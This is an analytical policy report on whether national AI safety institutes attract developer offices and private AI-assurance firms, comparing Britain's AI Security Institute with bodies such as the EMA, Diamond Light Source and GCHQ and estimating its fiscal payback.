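Singapore is the other place where a developer opened an office and signed a safety agreement together. In October 2026, Anthropic opened an office there and signed a memorandum with the government on AI safety, security and the evaluation of models. It plans technical exchanges with Singapore's safety and assurance institutions (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). This may support the case for institutes, but the memorandum also covers the adoption of AI, and the government is a large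 customer. More than 1,500 of its engineers use Anthropic's coding tool, and the bank DBS and the sovereign wealth fund GIC are introducing Claude. Anthropic has not said how many people it will employ in Singapore. OpenAI had already announced a laboratory there in May, with about 200 jobs and S$300 million of investment.

The table covers ten of Anthropic's offices abroad and three of OpenAI's. It counts only national institutes, so it leaves out the European Union's AI Office, which started work in 2024 and also covers Ireland, France and Germany.

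| Office | Opened or announced | National institute at the time? | Reason the company gave | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, London | June 2023 | No | Talent and technology companies | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Dublin | September 2023 | No | Not reported | IAPP |
| Anthropic, London | 2023 | Unclear | Not reported for 2023; customers, talent and institutions for the 2026 expansion | WIRED |
| Anthropic, Dublin | By November 2025 | No | European customers | Anthropic |
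| Anthropic, Zurich | By November 2025 | No | Not reported; a small research office | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Tokyo | By November 2025 | Yes | Customer demand | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Seoul | By November 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Bengaluru | By November 2025 | Announced | Not reported | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Paris | November 2025 | Yes | Large companies and heavy use of Claude | Anthropic |
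| Anthropic, Munich | November 2025 | No | Large companies and heavy use of Claude | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Sydney | By April 2026 | Announced, not yet open | Not reported | AI News |
| OpenAI, Singapore | May 2026 | Yes | Not reported | Constantin |
| Anthropic, Singapore | October 2026 | Yes | Not reported; signed a safety agreement | Constantin |

Five of the thirteen offices are in countries that had an institute at the time, and five are in countries that did not. The other three cases are unclear or fall between an institute's announcement and its opening.

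Anthropic's Paris and Munich offices are the closest thing to a fair comparison. Anthropic announced them on the same day, and France and Germany are neighbours with large economies and the same EU law. France had a national safety institute and Germany did not. Anthropic called both countries "natural hubs", citing their big companies and how much their people use Claude. The French institute may have made the Paris office larger than it would have been, but an institute wasn't a condition for getting an office, since Germany got one without it.

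In Canada, by contrast, having an institute had not been enough to attract an Anthropic office. None of the twelve cities where the company had or planned offices in November 2025 was Canadian, perhaps because it could serve Canadian customers from Seattle or New York.

### Why thirteen offices cannot settle it

If an institute raised the chance that a developer opens an office in a country from 60 to 80 per cent, that would be a large effect. Even so, a researcher would need about 80 countries with an institute and 80 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it with a conventional statistical test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count eleven countries with an institute, including Britain.

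Even 160 countries would be enough only if those with and without an institute were otherwise alike, but large economies are more likely both to found an institute and to attract developers. The only large economies in the table without an institute are Germany and, in June 2023, Britain, and both got an office.

The thirteen decisions are not independent either, because only two companies made them. If Anthropic's managers have a policy of following their biggest customers, that policy determines several of the thirteen. OpenAI's arrival in a city also gives Anthropic a reason to go there and recruit, so an analyst who counts the two offices separately would count one cause twice.

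The size of each office would be better evidence than its existence, since an institute is more likely to affect how many people a developer employs in a country than whether it comes. But companies seldom publish headcounts by city, and the figures they do publish are often for how many people an office can hold rather than how many work there.

### Has an institute kept a developer away?

An institute might also deter developers. Its staff could publish findings that embarrass a company or that ministers use to justify a new law. None of the decisions in the table looks like an attempt to avoid an institute, although a company that stayed away for this reason would probably not say so.

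The British institute is also unlikely to deter many developers because a developer that does not want a model tested can decline to submit it and keep its London office. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in September 2026 without giving it to the institute, the first time it had bypassed the British testers. Five months earlier, Anthropic had promised to work more closely with them.

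*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that Washington alone would review frontier models. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute so that the United States could secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). The request was about national security, and the companies' London offices had no obvious part in it.

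The Americans relented in October, after lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Hundreds of jobs in London had not guaranteed Britain access to the models, so a country that hopes its institute will attract offices should not assume that the offices will protect the institute's work.

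Developers turn down investments for reasons unrelated to safety institutes. In April 2026, the week before it announced its King's Cross office, OpenAI paused its main data-centre project in Britain, blaming high energy costs and an unfavourable regulatory environment. Britain had the same institute when OpenAI made both decisions, so the institute cannot explain why one investment went ahead and the other did not. Energy prices can at least partly explain it, because a data centre uses far more electricity than an office. The complaint about regulation could refer to planning, copyright or several other areas, but the institute does not write the rules in any of them.

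Binding AI laws could more plausibly deter developers than advisory institutes could. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers and request access to their models, although Constantin reports that it has struggled to get access, including to Mythos. Anthropic nevertheless signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in July 2025 and announced the Paris and Munich offices four months later. If a body with legal powers did not stop Anthropic from expanding in the EU, a purely advisory one is unlikely to stop it elsewhere.

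Two of the best-known research sites, OpenAI's London hub and Anthropic's Zurich office, are outside the EU, while the Paris and Munich offices are mainly commercial. Developers would gain little legal protection by moving researchers away from EU regulators, because the AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever they are built. London and Zurich also have strong universities and many AI researchers, which is reason enough to go there.

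Britain may soon provide better evidence. If Parliament passes the clause the government tabled in October, officials could inspect AI companies and test their systems without permission, whereas testing is now voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI would then have to decide how fully to staff their new London offices.

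## Have safety institutes created a market for private testing firms?

In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri partly credited Britain's AI Security Institute with 12,500 jobs. They wrote that an "organic ecosystem" had emerged around the institute and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, adding more than £1 billion a year to the economy. That would be a far larger benefit than the few dozen jobs the institute might have added at Anthropic's London office. Advocates predict this kind of growth, with testing firms clustering around an institute.

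The numbers come from *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Britain has an AI assurance industry of about that size if assurance is defined broadly. But DSIT did not credit the institute with creating it, and most of it probably existed before the institute opened.

### What DSIT counted

The consultancy Frontier Economics estimated for DSIT that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance. It estimated that they employed 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion of gross value added, or about £80,000 per worker. Other contractors surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, interviewed 30 more and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public.

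Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. They produce £0.36 billion of GVA, just over a third of the total, and most of them are small. The largest group is 225 AI developers that also supply assurance. Another 182 are diversified firms, for which assurance is one of several lines of business, and 33 are companies that adopted AI and do assurance in-house.

An AI developer can employ its own assurance workers without hiring an independent firm. If it moves ten engineers from building models to testing them, the assurance workforce may grow by ten while the number of jobs in the country stays the same.

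### Why the institute cannot take credit for 12,500 jobs

The institute was too new to have created the industry's 12,500 jobs. A footnote in a report on AI security by Imperial College London dates Frontier's assessment to May 2024, six months after the government founded the institute. Estimates of this kind also tend to rely on company accounts, which firms file months after the year they cover, so some of the data may predate the institute.

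The market was already growing when the institute opened. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* bases its forecast on growth over the previous five years, and the institute existed for only the last few months of that period. In a plan published before the institute existed, the UK government predicted that AI assurance would become "a significant economic activity in its own right".

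Cavanaugh and Camilleri's examples do not fit the figures well. They name a think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two firms, Apollo Research and Faculty. DSIT left non-profit and research organisations out of its count, so the think tank accounts for none of the 12,500 jobs. Faculty was already a large employer. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024) ranked it fourth by AI employment among companies whose main business is AI, higher than in the previous year's study. Where Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the ecosystem with these jobs, they do not say what either firm received from the institute.

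Between 47 and 69 per cent of assurance suppliers were in London, where the institute is. London also had 55 per cent of the offices of all British AI companies, according to DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023), which was published eight months before the institute was set up. Assurance firms seem to choose London about as often as other AI firms do, so their location does not support the claim that the institute created a market for them either.

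DSIT found that Britain's assurance market was larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France. It drew attention to Britain's venture capital and its strength in finance and professional services rather than to the institute, which is much newer. A country with many auditors and consultants can be expected to have many people who audit AI, though an advocate might also see the institute's influence in the size of the market.

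The claim is more plausible for the few firms that test the most advanced models. Their staff work on the same problems as the institute's staff, and the institute may well have helped some of these firms start or grow. But DSIT's figures combine these firms with hundreds of others, so they don't show how many jobs these few provide.

### Did the number of specialists rise from 17 to 84?

DSIT's market study reports that the number of specialist firms grew from 17 to 84 in about two years, a period that includes the institute's founding. The two counts come from different studies, which used different definitions.

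The 17 companies come from the March 2023 sector study. Its researchers used software to read company websites and assigned each firm to the one category that fitted it best. These 17 were in "ethics, trust and fairness", which DSIT renamed "AI assurance" in the next edition. All were "dedicated" companies, meaning they earned most of their revenue from their own AI products or services. Eleven of them had started since 2017, and together they had revenue of just over £34 million.

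A firm only had to offer assurance as part of its core business to be among the 84, so a company that also sold general AI consulting could be included without having qualified as one of the 17.

DSIT has published several other counts, and they vary enormously.

| DSIT publication | What it counted | Firms | Jobs | GVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sector study, March 2023 | Dedicated assurance firms | 17 | Not given | Not given |
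| Sector study, October 2024 | Dedicated assurance firms | 29 | 400 | £11 million |
| Sector study, October 2024 | All firms mainly in assurance | 49 | 800 | £68 million |
| Market study, November 2024 | Specialist firms | 84 | Not given | £360 million |
| Market study, November 2024 | All suppliers of assurance | 524 | 12,572 | £1.01 billion |
| Sector study, September 2025 | Firms with an "AI assurance" tag | About 880 | Not given | Not given |

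The November 2024 study found almost 16 times as many jobs as the October sector study, published two weeks earlier. Much of the gap comes from how the sector study counts firms. It lists each firm under a single heading, so a company that develops models and also sells assurance appears under model development. It also leaves out firms that only adopt AI.

That does not explain the gap between the figures for specialists. The 29 dedicated firms in the October study averaged about £0.4 million of GVA each, while the 84 specialists in the November study averaged £4.3 million. Either the November list includes much larger firms, or Frontier estimated GVA differently.

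The highest count, about 880 companies, also uses the loosest criteria. DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* (2025) gave an "AI assurance" tag to 15 per cent of 5,862 AI companies. A company could have many tags, and to get this one it needed only to show on the web that it was developing or using the technology. DSIT acknowledged that some of the growth in the AI sector's revenue came from companies relabelling existing products as AI.

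The sector studies suggest that the number of assurance firms grew from 25 to 47 between the 2022 and 2023 data, though DSIT, which made the comparison, warned that it had changed how it sorted firms into categories. To link this growth to the institute, a researcher would need to know when the firms started, but the main text of the market study does not give founding dates for the 84 specialists. Even if many assurance firms had started in late 2023, that would be weak evidence, because about 650 AI companies registered that year, a record at the time. The researcher would have to show that assurance firms grew in number faster than other AI firms after the institute opened.

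### Who pays for assurance?

According to the market study, most customers buy assurance to protect their reputation. For example, a bank that uses AI to assess loan applications may pay for an audit because it would lose customers in a discrimination scandal. Demand was strongest in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where companies already routinely checked products and managed risk.

Foreign law is another source of demand. British customers looking for assurance increasingly had the EU's AI Act and New York's law on bias audits in mind, according to research by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of British regulators. Experts interviewed for the March 2023 sector study had already expected American and European rules to create business for British firms. In its July 2024 summary of the market, the DRCF attributed growth to the spread of AI through the economy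 and the need for AI systems to meet good standards of governance.

All of this demand would exist without an institute. An institute could add to it by making companies more aware of what can go wrong, but DSIT's survey showed little sign of this. Almost all the business leaders knew of risk assessments (98 per cent) and performance testing (94 per cent), but only 35 per cent knew of red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Red teaming is one of the institute's specialities, so its work had apparently not reached most of the companies that might pay for private red teaming.

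A law could do more to create a market for private testers. When DSIT published the market study, the government intended to place binding requirements on the companies developing the most powerful AI and to strengthen the institute's role. If these requirements had included independent tests, private testers might have gained steady work, but the business secretary rejected such a law in 2026.

Customers might still buy much more assurance than they do. Frontier estimated the gap between the market's turnover and possible demand at £1.08 billion to £5.05 billion, a range that mainly shows how uncertain the estimate is. Frontier attributes the gap partly to buyers who don't understand AI and so cannot easily tell a good audit from a bad one. An audit can also benefit a company's competitors by making the public trust AI more, but the company pays the whole cost. Each company therefore has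 a reason to buy less assurance than would be best for the economy.

### What does the institute give to firms?

The clearest benefit is Inspect, the institute's free testing software. It gives a language model large numbers of questions or tasks, records what the model does and scores the results, so testing firms don't have to build their own software for this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri expect Inspect to lower costs for new firms and think it could become the industry's standard tool.

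They also argue that British firms would benefit most, because they could hire people who already know Inspect and work with the team that develops it. This may be true, but the advantage is probably small. Anyone can download Inspect, and evaluators in the United States already use it, so it lowers costs for British firms' competitors too. Many of its known users are public institutes and non-profit groups, which shows that the software is good but not that it has led to new businesses. Inspect is also of little use to the many assurance suppliers that sell advice and training.

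The institute can also buy services from private firms. A contract gives a young firm income and a respected customer it can cite when selling to others. But a firm's GVA cannot exceed its revenue, so the institute would have to buy at least £36 million of services a year to account for a tenth of the specialists' GVA. Because taxpayers would fund the contracts, the income would count as a return on the institute only if it led to sales to other customers that the firm would not otherwise have made.

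Grants work in a similar way. In the market study, DSIT promised extra money for the institute's Systemic Safety Grant programme and for work to stimulate the assurance market. It also said it would explore other ways to grow the domestic AI safety market, possibly including capital investment.

The institute may be able to help private testers more by improving their access to AI models than by giving them money. DSIT found that private testers struggle to develop good tools because AI companies will not give them enough access. The institute cannot simply share its own access, which developers grant voluntarily. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a pilot in which the institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, created secure enclaves for evaluating AI. An enclave is a protected computing environment in which a tester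 can examine a model without being able to take the developer's secrets. If enclaves work well, developers would have less reason to turn private testers away.

Former staff could also start companies. This is probably the slowest route, and it cannot explain much of the market Frontier measured, because the institute was then six months old. At first, the institute may make hiring harder for private firms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise it for bringing leading technical experts into government for less than companies pay, while the roadmap reports that assurance firms, especially small ones, struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. Private firms would gain later if staff left the institute with skills they could not have learned elsewhere.

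The institute's focus on advanced AI limits all these links with private testing firms. A firm that audits recruitment software for bias, for example, stands to gain little from the institute and faces little competition from it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to play a larger part by helping to decide what a firm must be able to do before it can test AI used in critical national infrastructure, such as power networks. The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), which checks the competence of testing and certification bodies, would certify the firms that qualify, giving the government a list of suppliers to buy from. This could create demand, but it would come from the government's decision to buy tests, and a technical body other than the institute could write the requirements.

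The market could use better standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes assurance work as fragmented and largely ad hoc. According to the roadmap, no UKAS-accredited organisation issues any of the existing qualifications in AI assurance, and as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. An institute with a strong technical reputation could help customers identify good firms, but this would not necessarily enlarge the market, since some current suppliers might not meet better standards.

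### The £11 million innovation fund

The government's main attempt to grow the market directly is separate from the institute's testing work. In September 2025, DSIT announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. It also set up a consortium to develop a code of ethics and a skills framework for the profession. The trade association techUK says in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* that it leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

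The £11 million fund is much larger than DSIT's previous effort, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which gave just over £500,000 to four teams working on audits for bias. But it is small for the size of the market, since an equal split among the 84 specialists would give each a single payment of about £131,000. According to a ministerial statement published by Parallel Parliament (2025), the fund will focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy, so it is partly a tool of industrial policy.

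DSIT planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026. Winners would have had little time to develop a product by the end of the year, let alone sell it. Once there are sales to count, the government should compare the winners' sales with those of applicants who narrowly missed out, because firms good enough to win a grant might have grown without one.

### How big could the market become?

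DSIT has published two forecasts for 2035. The lower one, £6.53 billion of GVA, assumes that the market keeps growing at about the same rate as in the five years before the study, even if many of the obstacles remain. That is about 18 per cent a year from £1.01 billion in 2024.

The higher forecast, £18.8 billion, requires growth of about 30 per cent a year. It assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it depends on the whole economy as well as on assurance firms. The government has described the figure inconsistently, as "over £18.8 billion" in the roadmap and "as much as £18.8 billion" in the ministerial statement.

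Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the roadmap for a forecast of nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, but the date in the roadmap is 2035. The difference matters because reaching £18.8 billion by 2030 would take growth of about 63 per cent a year.

The cyber security industry is a useful comparison because it also sells protection against the failures of another technology. It contributed nearly £4 billion to the British economy in 2019. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) puts the industry's gross value added at about £9.1 billion, which implies annual growth of 12 to 15 per cent, depending on the exact dates. AI assurance would have to grow faster than that to reach even the lower forecast, and would have to become twice as large as the cyber security industry is now to reach the higher one.

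An industry worth £18.8 billion would also need many more people, about 234,000 at the 2024 figure of about £80,000 of GVA per worker. Even at the £131,200 per worker that cyber security firms now achieve, it would need more than 140,000, over eleven times as many as in 2024.

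## Do other public bodies draw private firms to where they are?

Britain's AI Security Institute is only three years old, so nobody can yet have measured its long-run effect on nearby firms. But economists have studied older public bodies. Some of these moved between cities, which makes their effect on local firms easier to see.

The closest comparison is the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union. Like an AI safety institute, it employs experts to judge whether private companies' products are safe. It has much more power over companies than an institute does, because they need its approval to sell many new medicines across the EU. If the EMA attracted few companies, we should expect an institute to attract fewer.

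### The medicines agency moves to Amsterdam

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had been in London since 1995, and Brexit forced it to leave. *In the wake of Brexit, Amsterdam is the new London* (Walt, 2019) reports that European ministers split evenly between Amsterdam and Milan in 2017, and someone drew the winner out of a bowl. The agency moved to Amsterdam in March 2019.

Dutch officials soon credited the EMA with new business. City officials told Walt that eight health or life-science companies had opened offices in Amsterdam in 2018, "presumably" to be near the EMA. For the same year, the Netherlands Foreign Investment Agency (NFIA) counted 42 companies and nearly 2,000 jobs that had come to the country because of Brexit. But 900 of those jobs were the EMA's own, according to DutchNews.nl's *Brexit brings 42 foreign firms and 2,000 jobs to the Netherlands* (2019). By early 2022, the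 count had reached 316 companies and almost 8,000 jobs, according to NFIA's *Foreign Investment in the Netherlands Stabilized in 2021* (2022).

These promotional counts come from organisations that exist to attract companies, and the national totals cover every industry, including the many financial firms that needed an EU licence after Brexit. The 8,000 jobs are a forecast for the companies' first three years. *Beleidsevaluatie NFIA 2019-2023*, an evaluation for the Dutch economics ministry by Van Gent, van der Meulen and colleagues (2025), recommended that the NFIA publish the number of jobs companies create as well as the number they promise.

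Figures for the life sciences alone suggest a small effect. In late 2019, the Dutch government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that 17 life-science companies had chosen to invest in the country in 2017 and 23 in 2018, compared with the usual 20 or so a year. In 2018, the first full year after Amsterdam won the EMA, the number was therefore about three above normal, after being about three below it in 2017. The government expected a higher number for 2019, but it partly credited a new team that was recruiting life-science companies and was in talks with more than 125 of them.

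### Did companies follow the agency or the law?

Brexit gave drug companies a reason to leave Britain that was unrelated to the EMA's location. EU law requires the company that holds a medicine's authorisation to have a base in the EU. *BREXIT* (2021), a notice from the Austrian medicines regulator BASG, lists other things companies had to move out of Britain, including the testing and release of each batch and the person responsible for monitoring side effects. By November 2020, every British-based holder of an EU-wide authorisation had moved it to a member state, according to EMA's *Brexit* page.

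A company could satisfy the law from any member state, so these jobs would have left Britain even if Milan had won the draw instead of Amsterdam.

Some companies chose the Netherlands before the EMA's move there was decided. Alnylam, an American drug company, started looking for European sites in the autumn of 2016 and had opened an Amsterdam office by the end of 2017, at most weeks after the draw. In *Biopharma Looks to the Netherlands as European Hub* (Akst, 2021), its Dutch manager says the attractions were three university hospitals that had already run trials for the company, a skilled workforce and good public transport. Walt mentions three more companies that opened European headquarters in nearby Leiden. But *Dutch bioscientists hope for boost from EMA relocation* (Times Higher Education, 2017) reports that Leiden already had a science park with about 100 biomedical companies, which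 the Dutch government had used in its bid for the agency. Observers quoted in that article did expect the move to boost Dutch pharmaceutical research.

The most detailed independent evidence dates from before the move. *Analysis of effects in case of relocation of the European Medicines Agency* (White, Kadunc and Sunderland, 2017), a report for the Dutch health ministry, draws on consultations with 14 companies, regulators, investors and other organisations about how the EMA had benefited Britain. Most thought the EMA had seldom decided where a company went but had been a "secondary" factor for many. They saw the effect mainly in companies' regulatory teams and in the lawyers and consultants who advise on approvals. They saw little effect on where companies did research or ran clinical trials, which depended more on universities and skilled people. About half thought informal contact with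 EMA staff had helped British companies.

White and colleagues also estimated that the EMA might eventually add between 740 and 3,700 jobs to the Dutch economy, beyond those supported by its own spending. They got this range by assuming that the agency would enlarge the life-science industry by 1 to 5 per cent. They said they made this simplifying assumption because they lacked data, so the estimate is not evidence that the EMA attracts companies.

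Drug manufacturers still see some value in having the agency nearby. In a KPMG study (2024), they called it a possible advantage of the Netherlands, along with transport, political stability, quality of life and good staff. That fits what White and colleagues heard about London.

Comparing Amsterdam with Milan would test the effect much better than listing the companies that arrived. The two cities had the same chance of winning the draw, so Milan's record since 2017 is a reasonable guide to what would have happened in Amsterdam without the EMA. If drug companies follow the agency, Amsterdam should have attracted more of their business than Milan since then. With only two cities, though, a single large investment could distort the result.

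The Dutch did gain the agency's own jobs. More than 80 per cent of its staff moved with it, according to the health minister's letter in Tweede Kamer's *Geneesmiddelenbeleid* (2020). White and colleagues also expected 36,000 visitors a year to attend its meetings and spend about €12.5 million. The agency's salaries come mostly from drug companies' fees, whereas a country that founds an AI safety institute has to pay the staff itself.

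### How many private jobs follow a public one?

Public employees rent flats, buy lunch and hire builders, so a public body may create some private jobs nearby even if it attracts no companies in its own field. Economists measure this effect by the number of private jobs that follow each extra public job.

Faggio and Overman (2014), in *The effect of public sector employment on local labour markets*, compared English local authorities where public employment grew quickly with those where it grew slowly. Between 2003 and 2007, services and construction gained jobs in places with more public hiring, while manufacturing lost almost as many. A likely reason is that public employers push up local wages and rents, and factories that compete with factories elsewhere cannot pass these costs on to customers as a café can.

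Faggio (2019), in *Relocation of public sector workers*, studied a British programme that moved about 25,000 civil service jobs out of London and the South East after a government review in 2004. She compared private employment near the offices that received these jobs with private employment further away, before and after the move. If employment in both areas would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra growth near the offices is due to the move. Private employment grew more near the offices, at least in the short term. But this method can count displacement as growth, for example when a sandwich shop moves a mile to be next to a new government office.

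| Evidence | What the researchers compared | Private jobs for each extra public job |
|---|---|---|
| Faggio and Overman, 2003–2007 | English areas with faster and slower growth in public employment | 0.5 gained in services and construction, 0.4 lost in manufacturing; no clear effect on the total |
| Faggio and Overman, 1999–2007 | The same | No gain in services and construction, a bigger loss in manufacturing, and a lower total |
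| Faggio | Areas near to and further from offices that received civil servants | About 0.55 in total; gains in services, a smaller loss in manufacturing |

The total of 0.55 comes from Nathan et al. (2025), who summarize the research in a paper on the BBC's move to Salford. They give 0.21 for Faggio and Overman's study, although Faggio and Overman could not distinguish the overall effect from zero. *The Potential of Public Employment Reallocation as a Place-Based Policy*, a survey of research on moving capital cities and public agencies, puts the short-run figure for agencies higher, at about 0.7, and finds that the new jobs are in businesses that serve local customers.

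At these rates, an institute with 100 staff would add about 20 to 70 private jobs, mostly in businesses such as shops and restaurants. The number would probably be lower in London, where most of the staff would have lived and spent money anyway. None of the new jobs need involve AI. Frontier developers are more like factories than cafés in that they sell to customers everywhere and compete for scarce workers. An institute is too small to raise wages across London, but it could raise them for a few kinds of safety researcher.

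These studies sort jobs into broad sectors, so they would miss half a dozen testing firms that opened next to an institute. They also cover only a few years. Nathan et al. report that public jobs have a smaller effect than private ones at first, but that the gap narrows over two decades or more.

### A machine that scientists had to use

Public research facilities have a better record of attracting people in their own field. The Diamond Light Source, near Oxford, is a synchrotron, a machine that accelerates electrons to produce very bright light. Scientists use the light to study the structure of materials, from proteins to metals.

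In *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, Helmers and Overman (2017) compared the area around Diamond with the area around the runner-up, a site that the government had seriously considered for the same machine. Oxford was full of scientists before the machine arrived, so the runner-up's area gives a better idea than an average British town of what would have happened near Oxford without Diamond. The two areas were still not identical, and Oxford may have been growing faster for other reasons.

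Scientists near Diamond went on to publish more research in related fields. In *Where top science gets done*, Helmers and Overman explain that the increase came from scientists who were new to the work, not from established ones who moved to be near the machine. That makes the result more impressive, because some other town would have lost any scientists who moved. Helmers and Overman expect the long-run effect to be larger, because clusters of researchers attract further investment.

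However, Helmers and Overman counted academic papers, not companies or jobs. Diamond also has a synchrotron, which costs hundreds of millions of pounds and is very hard to get access to elsewhere. A scientist who works nearby can bring a sample, see a result and come back with a better sample the next week. By contrast, someone in Nairobi can download Inspect, the AI Security Institute's testing software, as easily as someone in London.

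Governments could learn more by studying the public bodies they set up in future. What Works Growth, a British research centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, recommended in *Public sector relocation* (2023) that the government commit to rigorous evaluations when it moves public bodies or sets up new ones. If a government planned a second office for its safety institute, it could publish the shortlist of cities so that researchers could later compare the chosen city with the runner-up, as Helmers and Overman did.

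### Biotechnology near the US health agencies

Washington's Maryland suburbs are home to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs laboratories and is the main public funder of American medical research, and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. They also have one of the country's most important clusters of biotechnology firms. An advocate of safety institutes could cite Maryland as proof that companies gather around a trusted regulator.

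Feldman and Francis (2003) traced the cluster's history in *Fortune Favours the Prepared Region* and credited three things that reinforced each other: the region's existing resources, people willing to start companies, and government incentives and infrastructure. Large public investments in science had prepared the region to take advantage of new technology. This is a case study without a comparison region, so it can show how the firms emerged but not how many would have emerged without the agencies.

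Feldman and Francis's account suggests that research mattered more than regulation. Founders of biotechnology firms need scientists, laboratories and investors, and tend to start near the ones they know. The NIH gave the region many scientists, some of whom could become founders. If being near the regulator mattered most, one would expect the biggest American clusters to be in Maryland. But Detroit Renaissance's *Organizing for Economic Development* (2007) profiles Boston, about 400 miles from the regulator's offices, alongside Baltimore and Washington as a leading life-science region.

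An AI safety institute funds some outside research, but far less than the NIH, which spends tens of billions of dollars a year. An institute's grants may support a few research groups in a city, but researchers can win many of these grants without moving there.

### Cyber security around GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the AI Security Institute both employ technical experts who look for weaknesses in computer systems, often in secret, and neither regulates the industry. But GCHQ is much larger and has been in Cheltenham, Gloucestershire, since the 1950s, so local firms have had about 70 years to form around it.

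SoGlos' *11 exciting projects that will help make Gloucestershire the UK's cyber capital*, an enthusiastic article on a local news site, counts more than 120 firms doing cyber-related work in the county and more than 1,000 cyber security professionals. It puts the industry's national workforce at 52,700. Gloucestershire therefore has about 2 per cent of the industry's jobs and about 1 per cent of the country's population. That is only about 500 more jobs than one would expect from its population, and not all of them can be attributed to GCHQ.

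Firms have also clustered far from Cheltenham. North West England had almost 300 cyber security companies, more than any other part of Britain outside London and the South East, according to Lancaster University (2025). Its researchers link the region's strength to industries that need protection, such as defence, energy, finance and advanced manufacturing. The region is not a perfect example of a cluster without GCHQ, which has had an office in Manchester since 2019, but most of these industries were there long before the office opened.

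One reason the effect in Cheltenham was not larger may be that GCHQ did not share its expertise. A politician who began campaigning for a cyber hub in the town in 2014 recalled in the New Statesman (2019) that the agency had a policy of stopping its staff from helping civilian start-ups. For decades, a company could therefore be near some of the best experts in the country and get no help from them.

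The government later changed course. In 2017, seven start-ups completed the first GCHQ Cyber Accelerator, which the agency ran with the culture ministry and Wayra UK, part of the telecoms group Telefónica. Punchline Gloucester's *First cyber security start-ups graduate from unique GCHQ cyber programme* (2017) describes the programme as the first step towards a new innovation centre in Cheltenham. If the number of firms in Gloucestershire has multiplied since then, the growth is partly due to this deliberate support. A government could offer the same support in a town without an intelligence agency.

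A new company can benefit from both departing government staff and government contracts. Surevine's founders brought expertise when it spun out of GCHQ in about 2008, and the state became an important customer. The company went on to supply the software for Britain's national platform for sharing information about cyber threats, but more than a decade later it had only 30 staff and a turnover of £4 million.

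### What would a company gain by moving next to an institute?

In these cases, private activity grew where a public body had something that firms or researchers could get only by being close to it. This was a machine at Diamond, mostly scientists and research money in Maryland, and skilled people in Cheltenham, once the agency let them help. Being near the EMA made contact with officials easier, which was useful to regulatory staff and their advisers but hardly affected where companies did research.

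An AI safety institute can also offer skilled people, and a few contracts and spin-outs, but it has far fewer staff than GCHQ or the NIH. If it let them advise young firms, each could help private business more than GCHQ's staff did for most of its history, though they would have to protect the secrets of the developers whose models they test.

Legal powers would not necessarily bring more companies. If Parliament passes the clause on inspecting AI companies that the British government tabled in October, a developer could comply by giving the testers access from California. Drug companies left Britain because the law required them to keep certain people and work inside the EU. A law requiring every frontier developer to keep a safety officer in Britain would similarly create some jobs there, even if the institute were in another country, but it would also give developers a reason to sell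 their models elsewhere.

The institute's secret work is the best reason for a developer to be nearby. If officials will discuss a threat only in a secure room, the developer might be justified in keeping a small team in London with security clearance, who can get there within an hour. Most testing doesn't require the developer to be nearby, because the institute's staff can access a model over the internet. They could have tested Mythos even if Anthropic had never had a British office.

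## How much tax would an institute have to bring in to cover its cost?

A government that spends £60 million a year on an institute gets its money back if the institute brings in £60 million a year of extra tax. If that tax comes from jobs at AI companies, this is the number of jobs it needs:

jobs needed = annual cost ÷ (tax per job × share of jobs that are additional)

The share of jobs counted as additional must exclude displaced jobs as well as jobs that would have come anyway. If each job yields £100,000 of tax a year and half the jobs are additional, each job adds £50,000 on average, and the institute needs 1,200 jobs to cover its cost. If only a tenth are additional, each job adds £10,000 on average, and the institute needs 6,000.

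Budgets give the cost, and company accounts give a fair idea of the tax per job. The additional share is mostly guesswork.

### What the British institute costs

DSIT (2025) planned to spend £66 million on the AI Security Institute in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, which it described as enough to maintain current operations. HM Treasury then promised the institute an additional £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but did not say over what period. If the institute spends the additional money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute's total cost will be £100 million a year.

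### The tax on an AI researcher's pay

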